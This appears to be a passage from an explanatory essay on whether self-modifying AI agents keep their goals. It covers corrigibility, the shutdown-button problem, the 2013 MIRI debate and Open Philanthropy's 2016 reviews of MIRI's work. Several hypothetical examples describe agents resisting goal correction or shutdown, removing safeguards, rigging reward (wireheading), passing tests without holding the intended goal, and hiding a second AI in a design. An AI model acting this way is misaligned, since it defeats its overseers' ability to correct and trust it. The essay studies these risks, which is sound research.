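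Hibbard had proved earlier that at least one optimal policy does not modify itself. That guarantee is weak because it also holds for the ignorant agent. Everitt and colleagues' theorem covers every optimal policy of a realistic agent, including those that break ties arbitrarily. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its code, so designers don't have to penalize self-modification and then write exceptions for the useful kinds.

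The theorem supports the idea that reflection keeps goals fixed, but it assumes much of what a theory of reflection would have to provide. It assumes that the agent knows what each modification does and can calculate the expected utility of adopting it. If the modified agent would be smarter than the current one, how to do that calculation is the unsolved problem of Vingean reflection. Everitt and colleagues call learning the effects of self-modification an important next step. An agent with poor inference could also mistake a harmful modification for a good one.

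The theorem does not rule out the separate danger of wireheading. A chess agent that never changes its utility function might still alter the chessboard program to report wins.

### When the goal is wrong

The main risk Everitt and colleagues see in realistic agents is that they resist correction. Suppose a warehouse robot gets a utility of 1 for each box it moves. Its designers notice that it breaks some boxes and want it to count only undamaged ones. The robot expects to move 100 boxes a day with its present goal, but only 80 with the new one because it would work more carefully. It judges the change by its current utility function, so it expects to lose 20 units of utility a day and has a reason to prevent the correction.

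Realistic agents could also undo safeguards their designers intended. If an agent learns its goal by updating its utility function, its current function may favour a future self that has stopped learning. An agent that explores by taking random actions may remove this behaviour, since exploring usually lowers expected utility in the short run and the agent may not see the benefit.

Soares and Fallenstein call an agent corrigible if it reasons as though it might be flawed and so allows people to correct it. They doubt that simple fixes would achieve this. An agent penalized for deception could look for ways to resist correction that don't meet the definition of deception. An agent uncertain about its values might listen to people, but it would still have a reason to protect its method of learning values, even if that method was flawed.

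In the shutdown problem, an agent should shut down when someone presses a button, without trying to cause or prevent the press. If carrying on is worth 10 to the agent and shutting down is worth 8, it has a reason to keep people away from the button. If shutting down is worth 12, it has a reason to press the button itself. Setting both values to 10 removes these incentives, but the designers would have to keep the values equal as the agent's prospects changed. The agent would also have no reason to repair a broken button.

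Leaving out reflection doesn't solve the problem. An ignorant agent would see no harm in a change to its goal, but it would also see no harm in damaging its off switch. A corrigible agent needs to understand its own possible faults and stay open to correction as it rewrites itself. Reflection is therefore more relevant to safety, but a theory of how to preserve goals would not be enough.

### Does safety have to come first?

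In the 2013 conversation, Steinhardt doubted that developers have to build in safety from the start. He saw a sliding scale between adding safety later, which takes more technical work from researchers, and building it in from the beginning, which takes less but requires someone to persuade developers to do it. Yudkowsky thought people might reuse individual parts of an existing AI in a safe design, but he was pessimistic about adding safety to the whole system.

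Yudkowsky imagined an AI that wants people to smile. As long as it can only get smiles by making people happy, it makes them happy, and it passes 10,000 tests. Once it can produce smiling faces directly, it does that instead. Steinhardt and Amodei found this AI implausibly crude, because they thought a system with such a brittle understanding of happiness would fail long before it became powerful. He answered that the AI understood the difference between happiness and smiles perfectly well, and that its programmers had misunderstood its goal.

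Yudkowsky accepted statistical testing when new cases come from the same source as the tested ones. If someone drew 1,000 items from a barrel without finding a fault, he would trust the next item from that barrel. But he objected that a much more capable AI faces different kinds of situations from those it was tested in. Amodei suggested that many potentially dangerous AIs would first make mistakes that stopped them from working. Yudkowsky agreed that an AI has to work to be safe, but thought it could work and still be unsafe.

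The smile example supports him on that last point, but it assumes the AI gains the new ability before anyone notices its goal. If its abilities grew gradually, people might see a harmless version of the failure first. Holden Karnofsky, who also took part, expected people to have many chances to test AI systems before they had to give one a final goal and let it act alone.

Other critics of work on the Löbian obstacle point out that programmers routinely prove facts about software, although no method works for every program. An agent could restrict itself to rewrites that are easy to check. For example, it could group possible world states into a few categories and verify every transition between them.

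Defenders reply that the obstacle appears when the new program will act on proofs that the old one can't yet see, not whenever a program is hard to analyse. They also doubt that ordinary judgement is reliable enough when small risks add up over many self-modifications. The critics' method still seems useful for components that don't reason about proofs, and it would leave fewer changes that need a deeper theory.

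### The 2016 reviews

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, examined five results from MIRI's theoretical agenda in 2016. Its technical advisers were Christiano, Steinhardt, Amodei and Christopher Olah, and eight outside academics also wrote reviews. It concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and that the agenda had little potential to reduce risks compared with other research it might fund. It called the second conclusion especially tentative. The advisers strongly agreed that the work was unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

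Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. It recommended $500,000 instead of the $1.5 million a year it had considered. It still recommended a grant partly because it didn't fully trust its own assessment. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) announced a larger grant of $3.75 million over three years.

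The best-received paper was about reflection. Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar had built the shrinking layers of trust into HOL, a system for checking mathematical proofs. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), an outside reviewer calls this an important milestone and estimates that only about 20 people had the background to start such a project immediately. The reviewer also notes that nobody had yet tried the method on software that updates itself.

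Two of Open Philanthropy's advisers doubted that the obstacle would matter in practice. One expected AI systems to reason mostly by rules of thumb and to use logic only when it helped. The other thought people would probably train systems to reason well and then test how reliable they were.

Another review discusses a forerunner of logical induction that guarantees a reasoner will eventually recognise certain patterns. It points out that this guarantee allows a reasoner to be certain of something false today, as long as it would correct the mistake with more computation, while a reasoner that misses the patterns can still be safe if it is suitably uncertain. The same point applies to many asymptotic results.

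Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, agreed that advanced AI would almost certainly not be based on logic. He argued that if a method of self-reference fails in its ideal form, a rule of thumb that approximates it will probably fail too. He thought the real disagreement was over how hard it is to make a very capable AI safe without a principled understanding of its reasoning. He was more hopeful that basic research could change which kind of AI people built first.

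The reviews are weak evidence about the quality of MIRI's work, because MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress. Steinhardt and Amodei had also argued against parts of its approach three years earlier. The judgement about relevance has held up better, because today's leading AI systems are trained networks whose developers rely heavily on experiments to learn how they behave.

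### Can people check goals from outside?

The self-improving coding agents of the past two years show one way to do without a theory of reflection. In the main experiments with the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents, the researchers applied the same tests to each new version, so an agent didn't have to prove that its successor would keep the same aim.

Keeping the test fixed does not necessarily keep the agent's goal fixed. An agent that tries to write good code and one that only tries to pass the tests get the same score unless the tests measure the difference. The dispute between Turner and Cohen over whether trained systems pursue reward is hard to settle for the same reason, since both accounts can fit a long record of good behaviour. To find out which goal an agent has, developers would need tests on which the candidate goals lead to different actions, or a way to identify the goal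 by inspecting the network.

In the conversation that MIRI published, Amodei called such transparency the linchpin of the debate. Yudkowsky said that if safe AI turned out to be much easier than he expected, it would be because transparency was easier too. He expected developers to put performance before interpretation. He had once imagined a bank whose loan system was forbidden to consider race but used something correlated with it, and he said this had since more or less happened. Checking which inputs the system received would not have revealed the problem.

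Yudkowsky and Amodei also discussed an AI that designs a facility for curing malaria. The design includes a second, smaller AI labeled as something harmless, and the full explanation is too long for anyone to follow. Amodei suggested asking the first AI to predict the future with and without that component, since the two predictions would eventually differ. Yudkowsky agreed that this could work, unless a separate safety measure prevented the AI from looking more than a year ahead.

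Experiments, not this exchange or the theorems, will have to settle how well developers can read the goals of today's language models. But even excellent inspection takes time, whatever the technology, and an agent could change faster than people can inspect it. Suppose a team needs a day to examine each new version of an agent and can reject any whose goal looks wrong. It can check 365 versions a year, while an agent that modifies itself once a minute makes more than 500,000 changes. People can then slow the agent down, or they can let it or another AI judge most of the changes, which requires the kind of trust that a theory of reflection is meant to justify.
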